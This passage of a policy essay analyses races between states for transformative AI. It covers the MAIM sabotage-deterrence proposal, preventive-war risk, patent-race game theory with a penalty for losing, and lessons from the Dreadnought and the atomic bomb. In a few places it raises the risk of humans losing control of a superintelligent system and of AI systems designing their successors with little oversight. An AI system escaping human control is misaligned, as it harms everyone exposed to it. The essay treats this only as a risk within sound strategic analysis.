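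States can also reduce L for themselves. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends much stronger protection for infrastructure, practice in operating when systems fail, and a formal pledge not to attack a rival's AI programme. These proposals are for a country that now leads, but much of the advice also suits one that has no hope of winning. Such a country can protect its electricity grid and keep a second supplier of AI without needing a promise from anyone else. Whether these measures would be enough depends on whether superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. They would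 not help much against a sudden and complete military advantage.

### Theft, alliance and sabotage

States that never raced may suffer the penalty as well. Most of them have little reason to start, but they might still act, and a hopeless position in the race could make a state more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because China can compete.

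The cheapest way for a state to catch up is to steal a trained model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied them would obtain the result of years of research. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its weights safe from a determined state, and point out that even the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. But the state would still need computers to run the stolen model. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models, and a country with few data centres would benefit even less from them.

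A weaker state could instead ally with the leader, accepting some dependence in return for protection and access to the technology. A country that makes essential equipment for chip factories has much to offer, but it would be wise to secure its terms early, since the leader may need it less after reaching transformative AI. An alliance also wouldn't protect it from an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight.

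A state that could neither steal the technology nor trust its owner might try to stop the project.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race to superintelligence. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

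The argument is that a state close to superintelligence may soon be able to dominate others, and that if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either prospect gives other powers reason to act before the project is finished. They would watch it through espionage and, if they saw a serious threat, covertly interfere with the training of its models. If that failed, they would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Because every power would expect this response, none would make an open bid for superintelligence. The threat would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could allow them to develop AI more slowly under mutual supervision.

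Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each:

| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Together, these probabilities imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described and a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively but the United States doesn't back down. Another analyst could reasonably choose different numbers, but anyone who finds the first two claims plausible has to take the second outcome seriously.

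Critics have asked, first, what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that companies could approach this point in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 shows how hard it could be to identify the day the line is crossed. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states need inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack when it does.

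Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its electricity grid. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would notice a grid failure, but a laboratory could automate a little more of its research each month without outsiders noticing. They are more convincing when they expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

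A second criticism is that sabotage may only delay AI projects. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slows both countries' AI projects but stops neither. Mazarr argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, that most laboratories have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

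Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another colleague at RAND pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. If sabotage is the only punishment, a state with a one-in-five chance of success might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions, and that its rivals could then consider stronger measures. In effect, they concede that MAIM needs a threat worse than sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

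Mazarr's main worry is that MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence, whereas nuclear deterrence in the Cold War was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first. With two RAND colleagues, Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates this danger, and that their proposal would make it more manageable through agreed warnings and inspections. They are right that states would have a motive for sabotage without MAIM. But they also want states to avoid hardening their projects against attack, and an exposed data centre makes a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

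If MAIM did work, it would weaken the incentive to race without changing V or L. Extra research would hardly raise a state's chance of arriving first, because its rivals would undo the progress. But a state that could hide its research would have more reason to race, since its competitors would be holding back.

### Would racing provoke a war?

The case for racing mainly assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Those countries might then prefer launching a limited attack to waiting, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The United States might not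 respond to such an attack with its full arsenal, while a completed superintelligence would end their security for good. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. First, its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat them. Second, it might keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres, their electricity use and the work of many researchers. Third, its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning without attacking, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival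 that can't keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

This is a strong argument against anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, because they cannot consistently say that America could never tolerate a Chinese victory and also expect China to tolerate an American one.

But a defender of racing could deny the first assumption. Large gains in income, influence and conventional military strength would justify an expensive research programme, and a rival might resent falling behind but not risk nuclear war to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman allow for this position by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they considered the main American aim when they wrote in 2024.

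Another defence of racing is that the race is already close. If China is three to six months behind and expects to catch up, it has little reason to attack. The danger of an accident would remain, but that is a separate objection. People who want America to extend its lead cannot easily use this defence, because a wider lead would remove China's reason to wait.

Katzke and Futerman, like Bostrom, link a decisive advantage to a very rapid leap. But a faster leap means a rival must attack earlier, with weaker evidence. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. China might act too late if the explosion were much faster, and might not need to act if it were much slower.

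Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, but their explanation makes the intended game clear.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back whenever q is above one in nine. An agreement could therefore last even if inspections were far from perfect.

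The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing who expect an enormous prize would choose a number well above 10. Katzke and Futerman choose 2 because they think a state that raced alone would still risk war and loss of control. They add that whoever controlled a superintelligence could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

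They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous and cares only about survival, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent. An essay from the Lowy Institute takes the pessimistic view that both governments are already in this position. They know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

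*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats a deliberate preventive war as less certain. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and an obvious intelligence explosion might alarm a government as much as the Soviet missiles did.

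The paper is more useful in showing how a race could lead to war even if nobody planned to stop a rival's project. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure AI, so two states may disagree about which is stronger. If one has secretly planted malicious software in the other's military networks, both may be confident of victory. A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent might keep its weapons ready to launch at shorter notice or automate the decision to launch them, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon may be right that nuclear forces could survive a superintelligent opponent, but a government that believed otherwise could still panic. Unlike Katzke and Futerman's argument, this one doesn't require states to be well informed and rational. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the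 world's advanced chips.

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and also judged preventive war unlikely. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. If they are right, the winner could attack a laggard that kept working on its own AGI after losing the race, and L would include that danger.

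Leaders' beliefs about the technology may matter as much as its actual capabilities. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. The newsletter Import AI concluded from Burdette and Demelash's research that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make war more likely. Yet Katzke and Futerman's hopes for an agreement depend on governments understanding how powerful it could become. A government persuaded that superintelligence would be decisive has more reason both to accept limits on its own project and to attack another country's.

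## How it differs from a patent race

Economists studied races for a discovery, usually for a patent, long before anyone applied the idea to states and AI. In the textbook version, several firms pay for research on the same invention. None of them knows when it will succeed, but a firm that spends more is more likely to succeed in any given year. The first to succeed gets the patent and its profits. The others lose only what they spent, and a firm that never entered loses nothing. A race for transformative AI also has a prize, V, but it adds the penalty for losing, L, which changes when it makes sense to compete.

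### Do more rivals make each firm try harder?

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, concluded that each firm puts in less effort when it has more rivals. In Loury's model, each firm chooses its effort once, at the start, and pays for it in advance. That effort determines the firm's hazard rate of discovery, which stays constant until some firm succeeds. If two firms each have a rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait is five years and each has an even chance of being first. A third firm would shorten the average wait but lower the other two firms' chances of winning. Since those firms pay the same whether they win or lose, a lower chance of winning gives them less reason to put in effort.

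Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result, that each firm tries harder when it has more rivals. Their firms pay for research year by year and stop paying when one of them succeeds. Each firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the difference between the value of winning today and the value of still being in the race. Another rival lowers the value of still being in the race, which increases that difference and leads the firm to speed up further.

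Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a discovery rate of h costs 400h² a year, so a 10 percent rate costs 4 and a 20 percent rate costs 16. In Lee and Wilde's model, two competing firms would each choose a rate of 9.4 percent and spend 3.6 a year. A third firm would raise each one's rate to 10.4 percent and its spending to 4.3. If the firms instead paid 1,350h² up front, as in Loury's model, a third firm would lower each one's rate from 9.4 to 8.6 percent.

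Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, pointed out that the two results are not strictly comparable, because Loury measured total spending and Lee and Wilde measured annual spending. In the example, adding a third firm shortens the average race from 5.3 years to 3.2. Each of Lee and Wilde's firms then spends more per year but can expect to spend less in total, about 14 instead of 19.

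AI research has both kinds of cost. A company must pay for a data centre before training anything there, but it can stop paying for researchers and electricity at any time. Vickers combined both kinds in one model and found no clear answer to whether firms try harder when another joins. The owner of a data centre can still rent it out after losing the race, so AI is probably closer to Lee and Wilde's case than its huge upfront costs suggest. In Gan's model of AI companies, with each additional competitor, the others require a larger reduction in danger to accept a month's delay.

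### Adding a penalty

Lee and Wilde's model does not include a penalty for losing. The following extension adds one as an illustration and is not a result from their paper.

Let h be a state's own annual rate of discovery, a its rival's rate, r the discount rate and x the annual cost of the state's programme. In each year of the race, the state has a chance h of gaining V and a chance a of suffering L, and it pays x. The race ends at the combined rate a + h, and discounting shrinks whatever comes later at the rate r, so racing is worth

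(hV − aL − x)/(r + a + h).

A state that stays out saves x and gives up its chance of V, but it is still exposed to L. Staying out is worth

−aL/(r + a).

The state does better by racing if

x < h[V + aL/(r + a)].

The right-hand side is the most it will spend. The table gives this limit for a discount rate of 0.05 and a discovery rate of 0.1 for each state that races.

| Prize V | Penalty L | Limit if the rival races | Limit if the rival stays out |
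|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 6.7 | 0 |

A prize gives a state reason to race whatever its rival does, while a penalty gives it reason to race only if its rival is racing. With no penalty, the limit is 10 in both columns, because a rival that may end the race early reduces the state's expected winnings and expected costs in the same proportion. In the bottom row, the state would spend nothing if its rival stayed out, because it would have nothing to fear.

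Suppose two states have no use for transformative AI but each would lose 100 if the other got it. A programme costs 4 a year. If both stay out, each gets 0. If both race, each gets −56, which is better than the −66.7 a state gets by staying out while the other races. A state that races alone gets −26.7, because it pays for research it does not want. Fear alone therefore produces a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which neither does. In this example, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 71 percent likely to race.

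When both the prize and the penalty are 100, the type of game depends on what a programme costs. At 8 a year, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up with −32, when they would have had 0 if neither had raced. At 12 a year, racing is worthwhile only against a rival that races, so the states are in a coordination game. Above 16.7, neither races. With no penalty, two states running programmes that cost 8 a year would each expect to gain 8, so both would be better off than if neither raced. At that cost, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the penalty exceeds 20.

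So far the state has had to choose between one programme and none. If it can also choose how much to spend, it does best when

h′[V(r + a) + aL + x] = r + a + h,

where h′ is the increase in its discovery rate from one more unit of annual spending. The penalty appears only in the term aL. If the rival is not racing, a is zero and the penalty drops out, so it affects neither whether the state races nor how fast. If V is zero as well, the left side is h′x. With diminishing returns to research, h′x is never more than h, so it cannot reach r + h and the state spends nothing.

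With the earlier cost of 400h² a year, two states competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 3.6 a year with no penalty for losing and 10.2 with a penalty of 100. With the penalty but no prize, either both would spend nothing or each would spend 1 a year, giving each a discovery rate of 5 percent a year.

In this case, however, restraint is fragile, because a very small programme costs almost nothing. If one state chose a discovery rate of 1 percent, the other's best reply would be 1.8 percent. The first would then go to 2.8 percent, and they would keep raising their rates towards 5 percent. Restraint is more stable if only a large programme has any chance of success, because neither side can then enter the race in small steps. Frontier AI is closer to this second case because it requires enormous data centres, at least until the computing power it needs becomes cheap.

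### Patent races driven by fear

Economists had already studied a similar penalty in markets with an established monopolist. Suppose the monopolist earns 100, and a newcomer can enter the market only by winning a patent, after which the two firms would earn 35 each. The newcomer would gain 35 by winning, but the monopolist would lose 65. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery concluded in 1982 that the monopolist would outbid the newcomer. A dominant state might also have more to lose from a rival's success than the rival has to gain. But Jennifer Reinganum showed that uncertainty about the date of discovery can reverse the result, because a monopolist already earning good profits has less reason to speed up an invention that will replace them.

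Vickers and Christopher Harris studied an "asymmetrical" race, in which one firm, the challenger, wants the patent and the other only wants to stop the challenger from getting it. The firms take turns moving towards a finishing line, and each can see where the other is. Suppose advancing d steps in one turn costs (d + 1)², so a single step costs 4 and a leap of five costs 36. Both firms start 11 steps from the line, and the challenger, which moves first, values the patent at 50. Without a rival, the challenger could finish in single steps for 44 and make a profit.

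If the incumbent also wanted the patent for a prize of 50, the challenger would take one step and the incumbent would give up. To get ahead, the incumbent would have to pay 36 to leap five steps and another 24 to finish, and the total of 60 is more than the prize. Suppose instead that the incumbent doesn't want the patent but would lose 50 if the challenger got it. The incumbent would then be willing to pay 36 for the leap, because it could stop there. The challenger knows that if it came close, the incumbent could finish from six steps away in one turn for 49. The challenger therefore never starts, the incumbent spends nothing, and nobody makes the invention.

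A state driven by fear might hope to do the same, staying just close enough to outrun any rival that made a dash for transformative AI. This would be a cheap deterrent, but the state would have to see every step its rival takes and know how much progress its own money will buy, and AI research hardly meets those conditions.

Vickers also considered a "hybrid" race, in which the incumbent gains a prize by winning and suffers a loss if the challenger wins, while the challenger cares only about the prize. In the race between states, each side wants the prize and also stands to suffer a loss if the other wins. Vickers mentioned that case and called it harder to analyse, but did not pursue it, since a newcomer to a market can lose only what it spends.

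### Small leads and discouraged laggards

In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, no firm can be ahead, because a firm's chance of success this year depends only on this year's effort. A firm with ten years of failed research is no better placed than one that has just started. Vickers remarked that these contests are not properly races.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, published by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in 1983, models a race in which a firm's chance of discovery rises the longer it has worked on the problem. A single firm could expect a profit, but two firms that both kept going would expect losses. Under these conditions, a head start of a single day is enough to drive the other firm out. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower would then have to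 quit, and since it can see this coming, it quits at once, even though it might have won by luck. Economists call this preemption.

A follower stays in the race if it has some prospect of taking the lead (leapfrogging). Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If research has stages, a firm with less experience can make the preliminary discovery first and become the favourite. If firms can hide their progress for a while, a follower can draw level before the leader can react. In their model of hidden progress, firms that are level both hurry. A firm one step behind sometimes hurries and sometimes gives up, and a firm two or more steps behind always gives up. The faster the firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead needed to end the race.

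Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Whether a firm is far enough ahead to do this depends only partly on its distance from the finish line. A firm closer to the line may give up against one that values the prize more, is better at research or is more patient. When they added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

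Vickers's thesis has a worked example, in which the first firm to complete three stages wins. The efforts below are multiples of the prize.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

A leader with one stage left has about an 80 percent chance of winning against a follower with two. If the follower has three left, the leader's chance is about 94 percent, and the leader can work much less hard. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found much the same ordering of effort when people played such races in a laboratory. Level players tried hardest, followed by leaders and then followers.

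In a race without discounting that somebody is certain to win, a penalty for losing has the same effect as a larger prize, because effort depends only on the stakes, V + L. If V and L were both 100, every effort in the table would double. The follower would work harder than before, but still only about two-thirds as hard as a leader one stage ahead.

The same reasoning applies when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a larger prize makes level firms compete for longer but makes no difference to a firm two or more steps behind. A larger penalty for losing would not bring that firm back either, because it would spend money and still lose. A penalty can also discourage a follower that is only one step behind. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10, two steps at once cost 30, and the leader needs one step while the follower needs two. With no penalty, the leader hurries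 40 percent of the time, and the follower tries two steps at once 40 percent of the time. With a penalty of 100, the leader hurries 70 percent of the time and the follower tries only 20 percent of the time. The leader hurries more often because it has more to lose from being caught, and the follower tries less often because it expects this.

A penalty can, however, keep a laggard in the race if it has a real chance of winning by luck. In the extension of Lee and Wilde's model, a laggard with a discovery rate of 5 percent, facing a leader with 10 percent, will spend at most 5 a year if the prize is 100 and there is no penalty. With a penalty of 100 it will spend up to 8.3, so it would continue a programme that cost 6 a year. A leader in a race with a penalty therefore can't count on a small head start to make its rival drop out.

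This seems unlikely to help in Stafford and Trager's model, where a laggard can't find transformative AI until it has caught up. In the patent models, a firm with no real hope of winning can quit and lose nothing more. A state that quits still faces the loss L if a rival wins, so it might turn to sabotage.

### Rules that a race between states lacks

Under patent law, a tiny lead can bring the whole prize, as the textbook model assumes, because a firm that makes the same invention a week later may need the winner's permission to use it. If an American company built transformative AI first, no court would forbid China to run its own. To keep the prize from its rival, the winner would have to use secrecy or force, or stay ahead.

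Patent law also limits the prize. A patent usually expires after twenty years, and legislators can change that term if they think firms are racing too hard or not hard enough. Nobody sets the value of the prize, V, for transformative AI. The prize might be worth less than a good patent if rivals copied the technology within months, or far more if the winner could use its lead to gain a larger one.

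An inventor must publish how the invention works in return for a patent. A state developing AI has no such obligation and has strong reasons to keep its methods secret. The law article *Publish or Perish* argues that a firm which expects to lose a patent race may do better to publish its findings, because this can prevent anyone else from obtaining the patent. In Gan's model of AI companies, if every company published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead and they would stop competing for the prize. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and would be informing foreign rivals too. A state that fell behind could also publish what it knows, but no more than that, to try to spoil the winner's monopoly.

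The textbook patent race also yields no returns until the end, whereas AI research produces useful systems along the way. Income from these systems can make restraint much harder. In the earlier example, two states want no prize and fear a loss of 100. If their programmes, which cost 4 a year, also brought in 5 a year until somebody reached transformative AI, each state would run its programme even if the other did not. Each would end up with −36, though it would have had 0 if neither had started. The income turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma without adding to V.

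If enough of the benefits come before the finish, the race resembles a series of races. Vickers modelled two firms competing for one patent after another, each an improvement on the last. When the firms compete so fiercely on price that the slightly cheaper producer takes the whole market, the firm in front wins every patent and pulls away. When competition is milder and each improvement is modest, the firm behind may have more to gain from the next patent, and the lead keeps changing hands. By analogy, the leading state would have the stronger reason to pay for the next AI advance if even a small lead brought most of the benefits, but the state behind might have the stronger reason if small leads brought little.

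States can also trade what they learn during the race. Stafford and Trager describe a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue transformative AI. Money would not work as well, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Whether the two sides can agree depends on the gap between them.

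Finally, an accident with advanced AI might harm everyone, whereas one firm's failed experiment in a patent race does not usually destroy its competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when this danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. This is again a coordination game, but here the firms fear the technology itself as well as falling behind.

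Real patent races do not fit the textbook very well either. *Publish or Perish* notes that losing a patent to a competitor can cost a firm much of its revenue or drive it out of the market, so some firms are also penalized for losing. *Does Winning A Patent Race Lead To More Follow-On Innovation?* (2017) reports that patent races are common, especially in information technology, and that winners do significantly more follow-on innovation. But a firm's losses are limited. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Its employees can look for work elsewhere, perhaps with the winner, whereas most citizens of a state that lost its independence would have nowhere else to go.

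## How it differs from arms build-ups, the atomic bomb and other development races

Governments have raced each other many times with no patent at stake, mostly for weapons, and often the aim was to have more of them than the other side. Stafford and Trager point out that in a stockpile race, each further weapon adds less than the one before. Suppose a state has 100 targets and each of its bombs has an even chance of getting through. The first hundred bombs, one per target, would destroy 50 targets on average, the next hundred 25 and the third hundred about 12. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, yet this lead did not make an attack safe.

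In a race to acquire a new capability, by contrast, almost all the value comes with the last step, which makes it a pure milestone race. A state that has done nine-tenths of the work on its first atomic bomb still has no bomb to threaten anyone with.

Stafford and Trager place transformative AI between the two kinds of race, but closer to the capability race. The interim returns on AI research probably shrink as research continues, though less steeply than the returns on warheads, because a new technique can open up new uses. Returns might later rise sharply in an intelligence explosion, but Stafford and Trager acknowledge that an explosion is not guaranteed.

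The claim about interim returns is easy to confirm, since a company can still sell AI that is a generation behind. It is still unclear whether any later step in AI matters as much as the last step to a bomb. The comparison also leaves out chips, which are AI's equivalent of a stockpile. A state with five times as many chips can run roughly five times as many copies of a model. The race for transformative AI could therefore turn into a stockpile race as soon as a second state reached it, as the nuclear race did when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A state that came second with far more data centres might even overtake the winner, unless the winner had already used its AI to build a lead too large to close.

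### The battleship that made its own navy obsolete

Some arms races combine a new capability with a contest over numbers. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four. Its steam turbines also made it faster than any of them. It cost about £1.8 million, less than 10% more than its predecessors. It made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of these than any other country.

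For Britain, then, the prize for building the ship first was small and perhaps negative. Its reason to build was the penalty for coming second. American and Japanese designers were already working on battleships with similar guns. If either country had finished first, Britain's older fleet would have lost its value anyway, and Britain would have had no replacement at sea. A dominant power can have good reason to introduce a technology that wipes out its own lead, provided its rivals really are close behind.

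Britain was ahead of Germany for a little under three years. Germany laid down no battleships in 1906 and commissioned its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, in October 1909. That ship cost about 37 million marks, 50% more than the German battleships before it, and Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for its new fleet. The expense was heavy, but Germany lost no territory or independence, and it now had far fewer British ships to catch up with.

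Britain kept its naval lead only by continuing to outbuild Germany. Its annual naval budget rose from about £31 million in 1907–08 to more than £50 million in 1914–15. By one common count, it entered the First World War with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. The technology also spread through trade. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts from British shipyards. Argentina and Chile, which had no part in the Anglo-German race, then felt obliged to buy their own.

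### The German bomb that nobody was building

Fear of coming second also drove the race for the atomic bomb. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the fear that Germany alone would have nuclear weapons was a key motive for both the British and the American programmes. The United States had a working bomb six and a half years after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The American programme cost $1.83 billion, equal to only nine days of the country's war spending. Its spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, and it employed some 125,000 people at its busiest point.

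The project spent much of that money to finish sooner. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) recounts that when the project had several approaches to choose from, it repeatedly pursued all of them in parallel in case some failed. This was expensive. By Ord's figures, the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, and the project finished the first of each within three days of the other.

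Germany was hardly in the race to build an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started", rather than that it failed. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, about one two-hundredth of the American effort after allowing for the size of the two economies. Its physicists never properly worked out how a bomb would function. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was far beyond Germany's means, though an all-out effort beginning by about mid-1940 might just have produced a few plutonium bombs. The historian Mark Walker disagrees about how hard the German scientists tried, but agrees that there was no large-scale programme.

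The Allies had some evidence of this at the time. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested that not all of them were working on a secret weapon. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British programme, studied the papers from the first few years and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote about a German paper that seemed to show great ignorance, but warned that the ignorance might be feigned. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on such clues, and add that by 1944 the American project had too much momentum to stop.

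The penalty for losing a race matters only if the rival is racing. With hindsight, the threat of a German bomb gave the United States no reason to hurry, because Germany was not racing to build one, though the fear was reasonable in 1942. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the project continued because of the war with Japan.

Japan, whose own nuclear programme had about 100 researchers, then suffered the penalty. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bombing. Historians still dispute how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan.

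### Four years alone with the bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* At the discount factor used earlier, an advantage of 1 a year is worth about 3.5 in total if it lasts four years and 19 if it is permanent.

The United States made it easier for other countries to build an atomic bomb by building one first. According to Ord, one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible at all. Before Hiroshima, a government had to commit huge resources without knowing whether they would be enough, and would lose them if they were not. Afterwards the Soviet Union, which also had excellent spies, knew that the effort would succeed and immediately expanded its programme. Other countries later found that they could build a bomb,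 or come close, for much less than the Americans had spent.

Some American leaders expected the American atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union more cooperative. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if the minister kept stalling (Battle, 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). But the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. It also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers attempts at such control from 1944 to 1951, by which time both superpowers had the bomb.

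The American monopoly on the bomb was probably worth more as protection. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, thought the United States was taking "a calculated risk" by economising on its forces to pay for Western Europe's recovery. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) describes how he relied on sea power, industrial strength and sole possession of the bomb to cover that risk. By 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies had another 75, while the United States and Western Europe had fewer than 20 between them. The bomb was extremely valuable if it discouraged an attack, but nobody can show that Stalin would have attacked without it.

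### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

The United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores in 1946 and only about fifty bombs in June 1948. Broiler, a war plan of 1947, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and repeating the attack if necessary. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, and they had some reason to expect that many. By the end of 1945 the plutonium plant at Hanford could produce enough for a bomb about every ten days, which would have supplied roughly 90 more by the middle of 1948. Trouble with the reactors explains part of the shortfall, and the country's rush to demobilise probably explains some of the rest.

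Getting the bombs to their targets was also difficult. Battle reports that only 22 bombers could carry atomic weapons in 1947. Some targets were so far away that crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The crews might not have found their targets, because their information was often out of date and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

A successful attack might not have been decisive either. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), by a committee under Harmon, gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of what an atomic offensive would achieve. The plan it examined began with attacks on 70 target areas. The committee concluded that these attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would strengthen most of its people's will to fight.

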